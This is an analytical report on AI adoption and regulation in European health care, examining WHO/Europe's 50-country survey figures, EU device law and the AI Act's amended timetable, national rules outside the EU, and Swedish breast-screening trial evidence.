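More recent figures also suggest that buying technology is easier than getting people to use it. ICT&health's *Europe's healthcare challenge* (2026) reports that by 2025 EU countries had reached 87% of their target for putting health records online, but in a 2024 survey only 28% of adults aged 74 or under had looked at theirs in the previous three months.

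Of the patients who answered in the Commission's study, 70% expected AI to make diagnosis faster and more accurate, and 63% were generally comfortable with its use in health care. But the same share worried that biased algorithms would lead to unequal care, and 53% saw a lack of regulation and oversight. Clinicians also wanted checks to continue after purchase. Of these, 84% stressed real-time monitoring of tools, while 49% of developers stressed monitoring after deployment.

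BEUC answers calls for speed by pointing out that in health care "the margin for error is measured in human lives", but delay can also kill patients. If Halland had waited another year for the rules to settle, its patients would have gone on waiting a day for treatment during that year. If the tool had missed as much as it found, they would have lost nothing by the delay. The case for adopting a tool quickly is therefore only as strong as the evidence for that tool.

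### Where the two sides part

Both sides want safe tools and clear law. They disagree partly about priorities, but much of their disagreement is about five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **What does the survey of 50 countries show?** Kluge reads it as use running ahead of governance. Most of the countries also named legal uncertainty as a barrier to adoption, which a manufacturer could quote in favour of simpler rules.
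2. **What does existing law already cover?** Industry thinks device law can deal with the risks of AI, while its critics see gaps, above all in the duties of hospitals. For the 26 countries outside the EU, the answer may be quite different.
3. **Do the tools harm patients, or help them?** Kluge's warning needs evidence of harm and the argument from delay needs evidence of benefit.
4. **Who pays when something goes wrong?** WHO/Europe wants liability standards for AI, but it isn't clear how much they would add to ordinary negligence and product law.
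5. **Do strategies and training change anything?** If a hospital's main problem is an old computer system, a national strategy without a budget won't help it much, and a training course may not stop a tired doctor from trusting a wrong mark on an X-ray.

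## What the survey of 50 countries shows

All of Kluge's figures came from a 60-item questionnaire that each government answered for its whole country. WHO/Europe published the results in November 2025 as *Artificial Intelligence in Health: State of Readiness across the WHO European Region*. The counts seem mostly sound, but several common claims about them are wrong, including a couple from WHO/Europe itself.

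### Who answered, and how

Adib and colleagues report that only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Monaco and Turkmenistan did not reply before the survey closed in March 2025. (All 53 countries in the region had answered an earlier survey on digital health in 2022, according to WHO/Europe's data portal, the *European Health Information Gateway*.) The three missing countries have only about 1% of the region's people, so interpreting the answers is a harder problem than any difference between the countries that replied and those that didn't.

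Each government nominated a coordinator, who found national experts on AI in health and combined their contributions into one reply. The number of experts and their knowledge varied by country. The questions were mostly tick-boxes, with space for explanations and links, and covered strategy and oversight, consultation and the workforce, law and ethics, data, uses of AI, and barriers to adoption. WHO/Europe's staff checked the replies for gaps and contradictions, asked coordinators about unclear answers, and verified some answers against documents.

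Documents are good evidence that a country has a strategy or a law, but probably much weaker evidence of what happens in hospitals, because a coordinator in the capital may not know what a provincial radiology department bought last year.

Adib and colleagues consider loose definitions the survey's main limitation, since each country decided what the terms meant. This probably explains why the answers to two questions seem inconsistent. Ten countries reported developing new AI laws specifically for health, but on another question only four reported having issued specific legislative measures on AI in the health sector, while 18 were working on them. Some countries may have counted a draft as a law in the first answer but not the second.

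The counts also depend on when countries answered. Some may have replied before the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. A country that introduced its first patient chatbot in April 2025 counts as having none.

### What counts as use

The survey found AI-assisted diagnostics in 32 of the 50 countries (64%) and patient chatbots in 25 (50%). Both totals combine three levels of use. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz (2025), in *AI integration in healthcare*, describe countries with established diagnostics as having used them for the past two years and planning to continue. Pilot use means that a country is still trying the tools out. Informal use means that a few clinical facilities have them, without formal processes or policies. Novillo Ortiz gives the number of countries at each level:

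| Use of AI | Established | Pilot | Informal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted diagnostics | 15 | 14 | 3 | 32 |
| Patient chatbots | 12 | 8 | 5 | 25 |
| Logistics, clerical and administrative work | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 |
| Symptom checkers and support for treatment decisions | 7 | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| Predicting how a patient's illness will develop | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| Surgery and medical robotics | 5 | 9 | 3 | 17 |
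| Remote patient monitoring | 3 | 10 | 3 | 16 |

The "nearly two-thirds" of countries that Kluge described as already deploying AI in diagnostics includes 14 that were only running pilots. AI diagnostics were in established use in 15 countries (30%), and chatbots in 12 (24%).

Even these labels are a poor guide to how many patients encounter AI. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz list France, Portugal, Hungary, Sweden and the Netherlands among the countries with established AI diagnostics, and Spain, Poland, Belgium, Serbia and Ukraine among those with pilots. The UK and Italy reported only informal use. A few British hospitals could easily read more scans with AI than the whole health service of a much smaller country with established use, but the smaller country would still rank higher in the survey.

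It also isn't always clear which tools belong in which row. Dell'Anna and Yilmaz illustrate AI diagnostics with a Slovak project in which software outlined patients' organs before radiotherapy, halving the time oncologists spent on the task. But outlining organs is part of planning treatment rather than finding disease. The chatbot row covers any conversational tool that assists patients, while symptom checkers share a row with tools that support treatment decisions. Neither row isolates the programs that give patients medical advice, which are the ones most people would worry about.

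Germany's missing answers matter more than Monaco's absence. Germany responded to the survey but, according to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, skipped the part on uses of AI. WHO/Europe still calculated the percentage out of 50 countries, so the 64% counts Germany as a "no".

### Putting the counts together

Some newspapers applied the percentages to all 53 countries rather than the 50 that answered, which makes little difference to the diagnostics figure. If none of the three missing countries uses AI diagnostics, the regional total is 32 of 53, or 60%. If all three do, it is 35, or 66%. Counting Germany as well raises the upper limit to 36, or 68%.

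The survey found chatbots in 25 countries. That is half of all 50 respondents, not half of the 32 that use AI diagnostics, which would be 16. Some of the 25 may not use AI diagnostics. The two groups add up to 57, seven more than the number of respondents, so between seven and 25 countries have both.

Four countries (8%) have a health-specific AI strategy and seven more (14%) are preparing one. Even if all 11 are among the 32 countries that use AI diagnostics, 28 of the 32 have no such strategy, and 21 of those are not preparing one.

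Four countries (8%) also have liability standards for AI in health, which Adib and colleagues define to include guidance on how existing standards apply. At least 28 of the 32 user countries therefore lack such standards. The four may not be the same four that have a strategy. Specific legislative measures on AI in health and ethical guidelines written for health are each also reported by 8% of countries.

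Some less quoted counts support Kluge better than the one he opened with. Only 12 countries (24%) have a government agency that monitors AI in health care, so at least 20 of the 32 countries that use AI diagnostics have none. Another 13 countries are setting one up. More countries, 27 (54%), have an agency that assesses and approves AI systems for health. Governments may find it easier to check a product once than to keep monitoring it. An agency that notices when an AI tool for detecting fractures starts to miss them probably protects hospital patients better than a strategy document does, so the monitoring figure is more worrying.

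Even fewer countries, five (10%), have policies on how people affected by AI can file a complaint. Another 32 countries (64%) said they had no policies on AI in the health sector or weren't sure whether they had any. The uncertainty is notable because the respondents included experts chosen by their governments, though it may reflect who filled in the form as much as the situation in the country.

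Nineteen of the 50 countries (38%) have introduced no ethical guidance, but only 14 (28%) have issued any, and ten of those have general guidelines rather than ones for health. Some of the other 17 may be drafting guidance or may not know whether they have any. The claim in the press that most health ministries had written nothing down is still too broad, but on ethics it is closer to the truth than Kluge's figure of almost 40% suggests.

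### General AI strategies

Most countries have an AI strategy of some kind, which is the strongest objection to Kluge's opening figure. Adib and colleagues counted 33 countries (66%) with a general, cross-sector strategy and eight more (16%) that were developing one. All seven respondents in western Europe have a cross-sector strategy. None of the four in central Asia does, though three are developing one.

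Of the 50 countries, 32 use AI diagnostics and 33 have a general AI strategy, so at least 15 have both. Kluge said that only one country in 12 has a strategy "to govern it responsibly", which is true only if a general strategy can't do this. The paper he co-wrote is more careful and describes a trade-off. A health-specific strategy can fit the health system better and take effect faster, but it may fragment regulation without wider coordination. A general strategy allows common standards and shared costs, but it may suit health care less well and take longer to carry out because many ministries have to agree.

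A cross-sector strategy might devote a long chapter to hospitals or mention them once. The count of 33 doesn't distinguish between the two, so it doesn't show whether these countries have planned for AI in health care. It does rule out the idea that 92% of the surveyed countries have no plan for AI.

Kluge also compares a loose measure of use, which includes pilots, with a strict measure of governance, which includes only finished strategies devoted to health. Under strict measures of both, 15 countries have established AI diagnostics and four have a health-specific strategy. Under loose measures, 32 countries have some diagnostic use and at least 33 have some AI strategy, so the gap disappears. The gap in monitoring and liability is harder to explain away, because a country can have a general AI strategy without inspecting hospitals or deciding who compensates patients.

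### Is legal uncertainty the "primary barrier"?

WHO/Europe's November 2025 press release incorrectly stated that 86% of countries "say legal uncertainty is the primary barrier to AI adoption". UN News' *UN calls for legal safeguards for AI in healthcare* (2025) repeated the error, stating that 43 countries reported it as "their top barrier".

The survey had countries rate 12 possible barriers, each on its own scale: major importance, moderate importance, minor importance or none. A country could call every one of them major. Novillo Ortiz's slides show the ratings, and the 86% turns out to be the sum of the top two:

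| Barrier | Major | Moderate | Minor | None | Major or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal uncertainty | 24 | 19 | 6 | 1 | 43 (86%) |
| Financial affordability | 23 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 39 (78%) |
| Data quality and standards | 17 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 38 (76%) |
| Capacity | 16 | 23 | 10 | 1 | 39 (78%) |
| Strategy | 15 | 18 | 14 | 3 | 33 (66%) |
| AI product approval processes | 14 | 20 | 15 | 1 | 34 (68%) |
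| Evidence | 13 | 21 | 14 | 2 | 34 (68%) |
| Infrastructure | 12 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 27 (54%) |
| Trust | 10 | 22 | 15 | 3 | 32 (64%) |

(The other three were cultural impact, which fell in the same range, and job losses and environmental impact, which worried few countries.)

Countries cited legal uncertainty more often than any other barrier to adopting AI. Of the 50 countries, 24 (48%) rated it a major barrier and 19 a moderate one. Almost as many, 23, rated affordability a major barrier, and a difference of one country is too small to draw conclusions from. The gap widens to 86% against 78% when major and moderate ratings are combined, mostly because of the countries that rated legal uncertainty a moderate barrier. Capacity ties with affordability for second place on this combined measure, though hardly any of the coverage mentions it.

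Kluge's claim that 98% of countries identify better patient care as "the primary driver" of adoption has the same fault. WHO/Europe also reported that 92% cited pressure on the workforce and 90% cited efficiency, and a country can have only one primary driver. According to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz, 70% of countries gave "major relevance" to improving patient care, 62% to relieving staff, 54% to reducing inefficiency and only 38% to reducing inequalities.

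A ministry may be uncertain about the law because it has no rule on who pays for an AI error, or because it has two overlapping rules and doesn't know how they fit together. The row on approval processes is closer to the manufacturers' complaint. In that row, 14 countries saw a major barrier and 20 a moderate one, which is clearly less concern than for legal uncertainty. UN News also quotes WHO/Europe's finding that nearly all countries viewed clear liability rules for manufacturers, deployers and users as "a key enabler". These countries are asking for clearer rules, which might be simpler than the present ones but would hardly be fewer.

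Governments also chose the respondents, and governments naturally think about law. Infrastructure ranked well down the respondents' list, but in the European Commission's study, which asked different questions, outdated IT was one of the obstacles that hospital representatives mentioned most.

Countries have adopted AI despite legal uncertainty. Of the 50 surveyed, 43 rated it a major or moderate barrier and 32 use AI diagnostics, so at least 25 must be in both groups. The uncertainty may have limited or slowed their use of AI, but the survey did not measure how much they would have used under clearer law.

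### The same answers, for the EU only

On 20 April 2026, WHO/Europe (2026) released a second report, *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, on the 27 EU countries, as part of a multi-year funding agreement with the European Commission. It draws on the same survey, so it gives more detail on those countries but does not update the data.

All 27 EU countries responded, with 20 (74%) reporting AI diagnostics and 17 (63%) patient chatbots. Subtracting these from the regional totals leaves 12 of the 23 respondents outside the EU with diagnostics (52%) and eight with chatbots (35%). EU countries were therefore ahead on both, particularly chatbots. Countries outside the EU differed widely, though. *European Commission Moves to Ease AI Rules as WHO Warns* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) noted that Georgia, for instance, reported obstacles in every area, from legal uncertainty to basic infrastructure.

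The EU counts also narrow the earlier range for countries that have both kinds of tool. Within the EU, 20 and 17 add up to ten more than 27, so at least ten EU countries have both, and the range for all 50 respondents becomes 10 to 25 instead of 7 to 25. (If Germany left the whole section blank, the minimum is 11.)

Half of the 50 respondents have a framework for governing health data. The share is lower among EU members (12 of 27, or 44%) than among the other countries (13 of 23, or 57%).

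UNRIC also carried WHO/Europe's statement that 81% of EU countries (22 of 27) involve stakeholders in shaping the governance of AI in health, a higher share than in the region as a whole. The regional figure seems to be 72% (36 of 50), since Novillo Ortiz bases the details of who took part on 36 countries. Of those 36, 15 consulted patient associations and eight consulted the general public. Sassmannshausen reported these as 42% and 22% of countries, but the percentages are correct only for countries that answered the follow-up question. Of all 50 respondents, 30% are known to have consulted patient associations and 16% the public.

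WHO/Europe described the two sets of results in different tones. In November 2025 it warned that AI was spreading without "the basic legal safety nets" that patients and health workers need. In April 2026 it wrote of "strong and consistent momentum" in the EU and of health systems building the foundations to use AI safely. Some of the difference is reasonable because EU countries have more law in common, but their gaps had not closed. ICT&health's *WHO* (2026), a trade magazine summary of the EU report, lists limited monitoring of tools after sale, unclear liability and few AI rules specific to health among the findings. It also lists affordability, legal uncertainty and poor data as the main obstacles, which are the first three rows of the regional table.

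Digital Watch's *WHO/Europe warns safeguards lag as AI use grows in health care* mixed the two reports, presenting the 50-country counts as new findings in an article about the EU. Readers who had seen the November coverage could easily conclude that WHO/Europe had surveyed the countries twice and found no change.

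## Which laws already cover AI in European health care

WHO/Europe's survey counted rules written specifically for AI in health, but a law can cover an AI tool without mentioning AI. The Medical Device Regulation has applied in every EU country since May 2021, and it covers pacemakers, hip implants and programs that read X-rays. So for much of the diagnostic software in the EU, WHO/Europe was wrong to say that AI is spreading without "the basic legal safety nets".

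The warning was more accurate about programs that write up consultations and about general chatbots, most of which medical device law doesn't cover. The EU has also passed rules on the two dangers Kluge described in Lisbon, biased data and staff who trust a machine too much, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

### How device law sorts software

Device law covers only software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and regulators judge that intention from the label, instructions and advertising. How people use the software doesn't count, so a firm can keep a product out of device law by claiming no medical purpose for it.

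In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the older medical device directive that software can be a medical device even if it never acts on the body. The program in that case checked a patient's own data for drug interactions and excessive doses.

Rule 11 of the Regulation then sorts most medical software by how much damage a wrong decision could do:

| What a decision based on the software could cause | Class | Who checks it before sale |
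|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible harm | III | Notified body |
| Serious harm, or an operation | IIb | Notified body |
| Less serious harm, where the software informs diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Notified body |
| All other medical software | I | The maker itself |

(Software that monitors the body has its own line in the rule and also lands in class IIa or IIb.)

The fracture reader belongs in at least class IIa, because doctors use its marks to diagnose patients. One could argue for IIb, since a missed hip fracture can leave somebody disabled. In either class, the notified body audits the firm's quality system and examines its technical documentation, including the clinical evidence. It mostly judges the firm's own studies and doesn't normally run the program on fresh X-rays. In May 2026 the Commission adopted further rules to make these assessments more predictable, which the industry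 welcomed in MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

Some programs on sale have never gone through such an assessment. The older directive let makers certify much diagnostic software themselves, and those products can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if their makers applied to a notified body in time and don't change the design significantly. A hospital that builds a program for its own patients doesn't need a notified body either, if nothing equivalent is on sale. So the CE mark, which makers put on devices to show that they meet EU law, doesn't guarantee that anyone independent has looked at the evidence.

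Device law requires makers to monitor their products after sale, which includes updating a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes. Makers must also report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died.

This probably works better for hip implants than for a program whose mistakes leave no trace. If the fracture reader misses a break and the doctor misses it too, the patient may go to another clinic a week later, and nobody connects the two visits. Even if somebody does, a single miss is arguably normal performance when the maker has stated that the program finds 92% of fractures, and it isn't obvious that anyone has to report it. The maker must report a significant rise in such errors, but it has to hear about them first. The Regulation only calls for governments to encourage doctors to report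 problems, though some countries, including Germany, require doctors to do so.

### What the AI Act adds

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems with few or no duties. It gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of high risk. The fracture reader is also high-risk, because a notified body has to assess it.

For high-risk systems, the Act is more specific than device law about both of Kluge's dangers. The maker must train and test the program on data that represent the people it is meant for and take account of where hospitals will use it, and must look for biases that could affect health. It must also design the program so that the person overseeing it can override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The instructions must state how accurate the program is and, where appropriate, how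 well it works for particular groups of patients, which a doctor needs to know to judge when to distrust the fracture reader.

Hospitals have to oversee and monitor a high-risk system according to the maker's instructions, and the people they assign must have the competence, training and authority for the job. A hospital that finds a serious risk has to stop using the program and tell the maker and the authorities. It must keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months and inform staff before introducing the system. (National law sometimes goes further than EU device law here. A German ordinance, for instance, allows only suitably qualified people to operate medical devices.)

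The Act doesn't require hospitals to tell patients that AI read their X-ray. Three of its protections apply to a separate list of uses in its third annex, such as hiring and credit scoring: a duty to inform people about high-risk systems, a right to an explanation, and a compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights. The health care uses on that list include emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public services.

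General-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, have their own rules. Their developers must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These rules don't require anyone to check whether a model gives sound medical advice.

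### The amended timetable

The "digital omnibus" changed the dates of many of these duties. Parliament and the Council signed the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July, and it took effect on 27 July. It attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (most of them) and AI literacy for staff | 2 February 2025 |
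| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the third annex, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The last date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices, according to *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, a briefing from the law firm Arthur Cox. It is one year later than the old date of August 2027, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives correctly. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports a two-year delay because it wrongly gives the old date as August 2026.

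The high-risk duties start in August 2028 only for new products. A firm that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. The Act gives this grace period to "operators", a term that includes hospitals, so a hospital using an older fracture reader may not have the new duties either.

The arrangement spares firms from re-certifying everything at once, but it gives them another reason to delay updates, because the high-risk duties apply once a system is significantly redesigned. The Commission could help by clarifying how much retraining counts as a significant change.

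Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. Cooley presents this as a new deadline for such systems in general, but the original Act already included it as a limit on the grace period. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on the country.

The omnibus also responds to the complaint about duplicate rules. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it can limit because product law already gives equal or better protection. It must not lower the overall level of protection. It can limit the articles on risk management, data, documentation, oversight and accuracy, and most of those on makers and suppliers. This power doesn't cover the article on the duties of hospitals and other users, so the Commission can use it to reduce the duties of the firm that sells the fracture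 reader, but not those of the hospital that buys it.

To ease the shortage of notified bodies, the omnibus lets those already working under device law assess high-risk AI for 18 months, under certain conditions. They can also use a single application to seek authorisation under both laws, where device law provides for it. The 18-month period runs from 27 July 2026 to late January 2028, ending about six months before the duties for devices begin. A firm that seeks assessment after the period ends will need a notified body with full authorisation under the AI Act.

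HealthAI held 20 consultations in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and found three risks to meeting the old 2026 deadlines: notified bodies may lack capacity, national systems differ, and coordination between regulators was untested. The delay doesn't solve these problems, but it gives governments time to do so.

Since February 2025, organisations that use AI, including hospitals, have had to ensure that their staff know enough about it. The omnibus has already reduced this to a duty to take measures to support staff in learning, and specifies that this "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy. Hospitals still have this duty for every AI system they use, however harmless. The Commission and national governments also have to help, and Cooley describes the duty as having shifted towards them. For anyone who thinks training is the answer to automation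 bias, the change is a small step backwards, because the old wording didn't define "enough" either.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The omnibus leaves most of the high-risk requirements for medical devices unchanged and only delays them, so someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also agree with her about the omnibus.

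### The revision of device law

Those requirements may never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would move devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, as the industry has asked, and would also amend device law itself. It had not become law by early December 2026, so devices are still in Section A.

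On 5 June 2026 the governments had no common position on the text, although their working party had almost finished reading it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). Several countries supported a single framework for AI-enabled devices, which the Council had rejected in the omnibus negotiations a month earlier. Some wanted the Commission to have fuller powers to set AI requirements for the sector. Several also saw gaps in the wider proposal and worried about the combined effect of so many simplifications.

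According to the same report, the Commission did no impact assessment because the key features of device law would stay the same. That seems a poor reason to skip one for the AI change, which concerns a different law and would remove duties that hospitals are about to take on.

Parliament is slightly further along. Its health committee voted on 3 December 2026 for a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The headline in the German pharmacists' journal Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, presents the reform as simpler approval for devices. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband, whose members sell testing, warned that fewer independent checks, along with exemptions from the AI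 Act, could create new risks for patients. Its complaint suggests that the committee kept the AI change in some form. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027 and will then have to agree a text with the Council.

The omnibus gives a good idea of what the move would mean, because it moved machinery in the same way. For products in Section B, the AI Act applies only its rule for deciding what is high-risk, a provision on testing in real conditions, and some articles that amend other laws or deal with the Act's own review. Any other requirements for AI in these products have to come from the product law.

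For machinery, the European Union required the Commission to carry over the technical requirements for high-risk AI and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not the duties of users. It also set a date, 2 August 2028, to avoid a gap in the law. If legislators copied this model for medical devices, the maker of the fracture reader would keep most of its obligations, but the hospital would lose the ones the AI Act was going to give it. The German Medical Association's fear on this point therefore looks well founded.

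### Three tools under the law

The laws cover the X-ray reader most fully. A notified body assesses it, its maker monitors it, and from August 2028 new models will have to meet rules on data and oversight. The laws do not cover how a hospital finds out whether the program works on its own patients.

**A program that writes up consultations**, listening to the doctor and patient and drafting a note for the record, is harder to classify. If it only transcribes, it is almost certainly not a medical device. If it summarises, whether it counts as one depends on what the maker claims it does and how a regulator interprets the guidance. Some makers register such products in class I, which doesn't require a notified body. If the program also suggests a diagnosis or a drug, it falls into class IIa or higher, needs a notified body and becomes high-risk under the AI Act. Two firms could sell nearly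 the same software under different laws because one of them advertises "clinical insights".

The main law for the ordinary version of the program is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It requires a legal basis for processing health data and a contract between the hospital and the supplier, and patients must be told what happens to the recording. It protects privacy well enough, but a confidential note can still leave out an allergy. No independent body has to measure how often such omissions occur before a hospital buys the program.

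**A general chatbot** usually falls outside medical device law, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms, because its developer offers it for general use. The developer must still make clear that users are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious, and must meet the duties for general-purpose models. If one company makes both the model and the chatbot, the omnibus makes the EU's AI Office the chatbot's supervisor, with exceptions for some sectors. That should be more effective than 27 national authorities supervising the same American firm, although the AI Office isn't a health regulator.

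The legal position changes if someone gives the chatbot a medical purpose. If a hospital puts a general model on its website, under its own name, to tell patients whether they need to see a doctor, the hospital may become the maker of a medical device, with the paperwork that requires, and of a high-risk AI system.

| | X-ray reader | Consultation writer | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device? | Yes, class IIa or higher | Not if it only transcribes; disputed if it summarises; yes if it suggests a diagnosis | No, unless somebody gives it a medical purpose |
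| Independent check before sale | Notified body | Usually none | None for medical accuracy |
| High-risk duties under the AI Act | From August 2028, for new or redesigned models | Usually none | None, but its developer has duties for the underlying model |
| Duties on a hospital that uses it | Support staff literacy now; oversight and monitoring from August 2028 | Staff literacy and data protection | The same if staff use it; none if patients use it at home |
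| What the patient must be told | Nothing about AI under the AI Act | How the hospital uses the recording | That they are talking to a machine |

### What EU law leaves to states and hospitals

These gaps are partly deliberate. The EU bases its AI legislation mainly on its power to run a single market, and its treaties leave the organisation and funding of health care to national governments. The EU can therefore regulate whether a firm may sell fracture-detection software in Portugal, but not whether a hospital there should buy it, who pays for it, or how many radiologists should then stay on the night shift.

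EU radiation law requires a hospital to test a new X-ray machine before using it on patients and at regular intervals afterwards. No EU law clearly requires the same for the AI program that interprets its images, even though a change of machine can affect how well the program works. The AI Act will require the hospital to monitor the program according to the maker's instructions, which is useful but isn't a trial on the hospital's own patients. A government could make such a trial a condition of funding without waiting for the EU to act.

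The Act will also require competent people to oversee the fracture reader, but it sets no limit on how many scans one person may oversee in an hour. A doctor with ten seconds per image would not provide much oversight, but might still comply under a careless reading of the law.

Payment rules can partly serve as regulation. Since 2020 German doctors have been able to prescribe certain health apps, and public insurers pay for them once the federal device agency has listed them. To stay on the list, the maker has to show that the app improves patients' health or care, a stricter test than whether it does what its label promises. But the scheme covers apps that patients use themselves. A German hospital would normally have to pay for a fracture reader out of its general budget, and might judge it mainly on whether it saves money.

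### Outside the EU

Some of the 26 countries outside the EU are nearly part of the EU system, while others have quite different laws. Norway and Iceland apply EU medical device law through the European Economic Area agreement. The AI Act, like other EU laws, binds them only once it is added to that agreement.

Other countries have signalled support without taking on any duties. The European Union's *EB158* statement at WHO's Executive Board called for "well-regulated" digital health systems, and nine non-EU countries in the region aligned themselves with it: Norway, Armenia and seven candidates for EU membership, including Ukraine, Serbia and Georgia. The candidates will have to adopt EU law before they join, but that could take many years.

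**The United Kingdom** regulates medical devices in Great Britain under 2002 rules based on the EU's old directives. Makers can still certify much diagnostic software themselves. Fracture-detection software often has an EU assessment anyway, because Great Britain accepts the CE mark. EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* sets out, for British legislators, the EU's proposed revision of that law.

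The UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has run a reform programme for software and AI since 2021. It includes the AI Airlock, a scheme in which the regulator and manufacturers test how to assess difficult products before the rules are final. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework, which the agency planned to publish in 2026.

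Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but English hospitals already have some duties that do not yet apply to EU hospitals. A mandatory safety standard requires a health organisation that introduces an IT system to have a qualified clinician oversee the risks and to keep a record of hazards. NHS England's 2025 guidance says that software that writes up consultations and uses generative AI to summarise them is likely to be a medical device, while many EU hospitals have less clarity on this point. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to use, recommended four AI tools for detecting fractures in January 2025, on condition that hospitals collect more evidence while using them.

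That is close to what the European academies asked for. It came from a funding and guidance system in a country whose device law is older and in some ways weaker than the EU's.

**Türkiye** has a customs union with the EU and adopted its own version of the Medical Device Regulation in 2021. An AI tool that detects fractures is therefore classified in much the same way there as in the EU and also needs assessment by a notified body. The AI Act doesn't bind Turkish hospitals, so they won't automatically take on the oversight and monitoring duties that EU hospitals will have from August 2028.

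Turkish patients may still benefit from the Act, because it applies to any firm that sells AI in the EU, wherever the firm is based. A maker that has improved its data and instructions for the European market has little reason to use worse ones in Türkiye. The benefit is greatest for products sold in both places, because a program built just for Turkish hospitals would have to meet only Turkish device law.

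**Kazakhstan** belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union, which has common rules on medical devices for its members (the others are Russia, Belarus, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan). The rules also sort devices into four classes by risk, and makers must register a device before selling it. As in the EU, a general chatbot with no declared medical purpose is likely to fall outside these rules.

In November 2025 Kazakhstan also adopted a general law on AI, which took effect in January 2026. It groups AI systems by risk and requires firms to tell people when a product or service uses AI. The law is binding but not specific to health care, so a hospital would still need more detailed rules on how to test or supervise an AI tool that detects fractures. The figures Kluge gave in Lisbon do not reflect the law, because WHO/Europe's survey had closed eight months before it was passed.

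## Whether AI diagnosis helps or harms patients

AI-assisted diagnosis is the most common use of AI in WHO/Europe's survey. The evidence of its benefit comes mostly from large randomised trials, while the evidence of harm comes from laboratory experiments and a few smaller studies of clinical practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors perform with AI, warns against making too much of this difference, because researchers usually design trials to detect benefit rather than harm.

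### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly divided 105,934 women who came for breast screening into two groups of about 53,000.

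In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of the same software. The program also marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the results don't apply to a program working alone.

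| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before a woman's next screening, or within two years of her final one. Some were visible on the mammogram, and others probably grew later. Sensitivity is the percentage of all screening-detected and interval cancers that screening found. Specificity is the percentage of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared. About 1.5% of women without cancer in each group had a false alarm.

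The researchers mainly wanted to know whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers. They had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed the test. The 12% difference, roughly 82 interval cancers with AI against 93 without, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

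The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 versus 89) and fewer were larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48), but the researchers presented these counts only as description.

Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds, so most of the extra cancers don't seem to be ones that would have appeared in that interval. Most of the other 60 or so would presumably have been found at a later round, and finding them early may well save lives. Some might never have caused harm. Finding and treating those is overdiagnosis, which means unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

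*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, counts finding the extra cancers as a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That seems reasonable, but a small invasive tumour can also grow very slowly. As Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses from the trial measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

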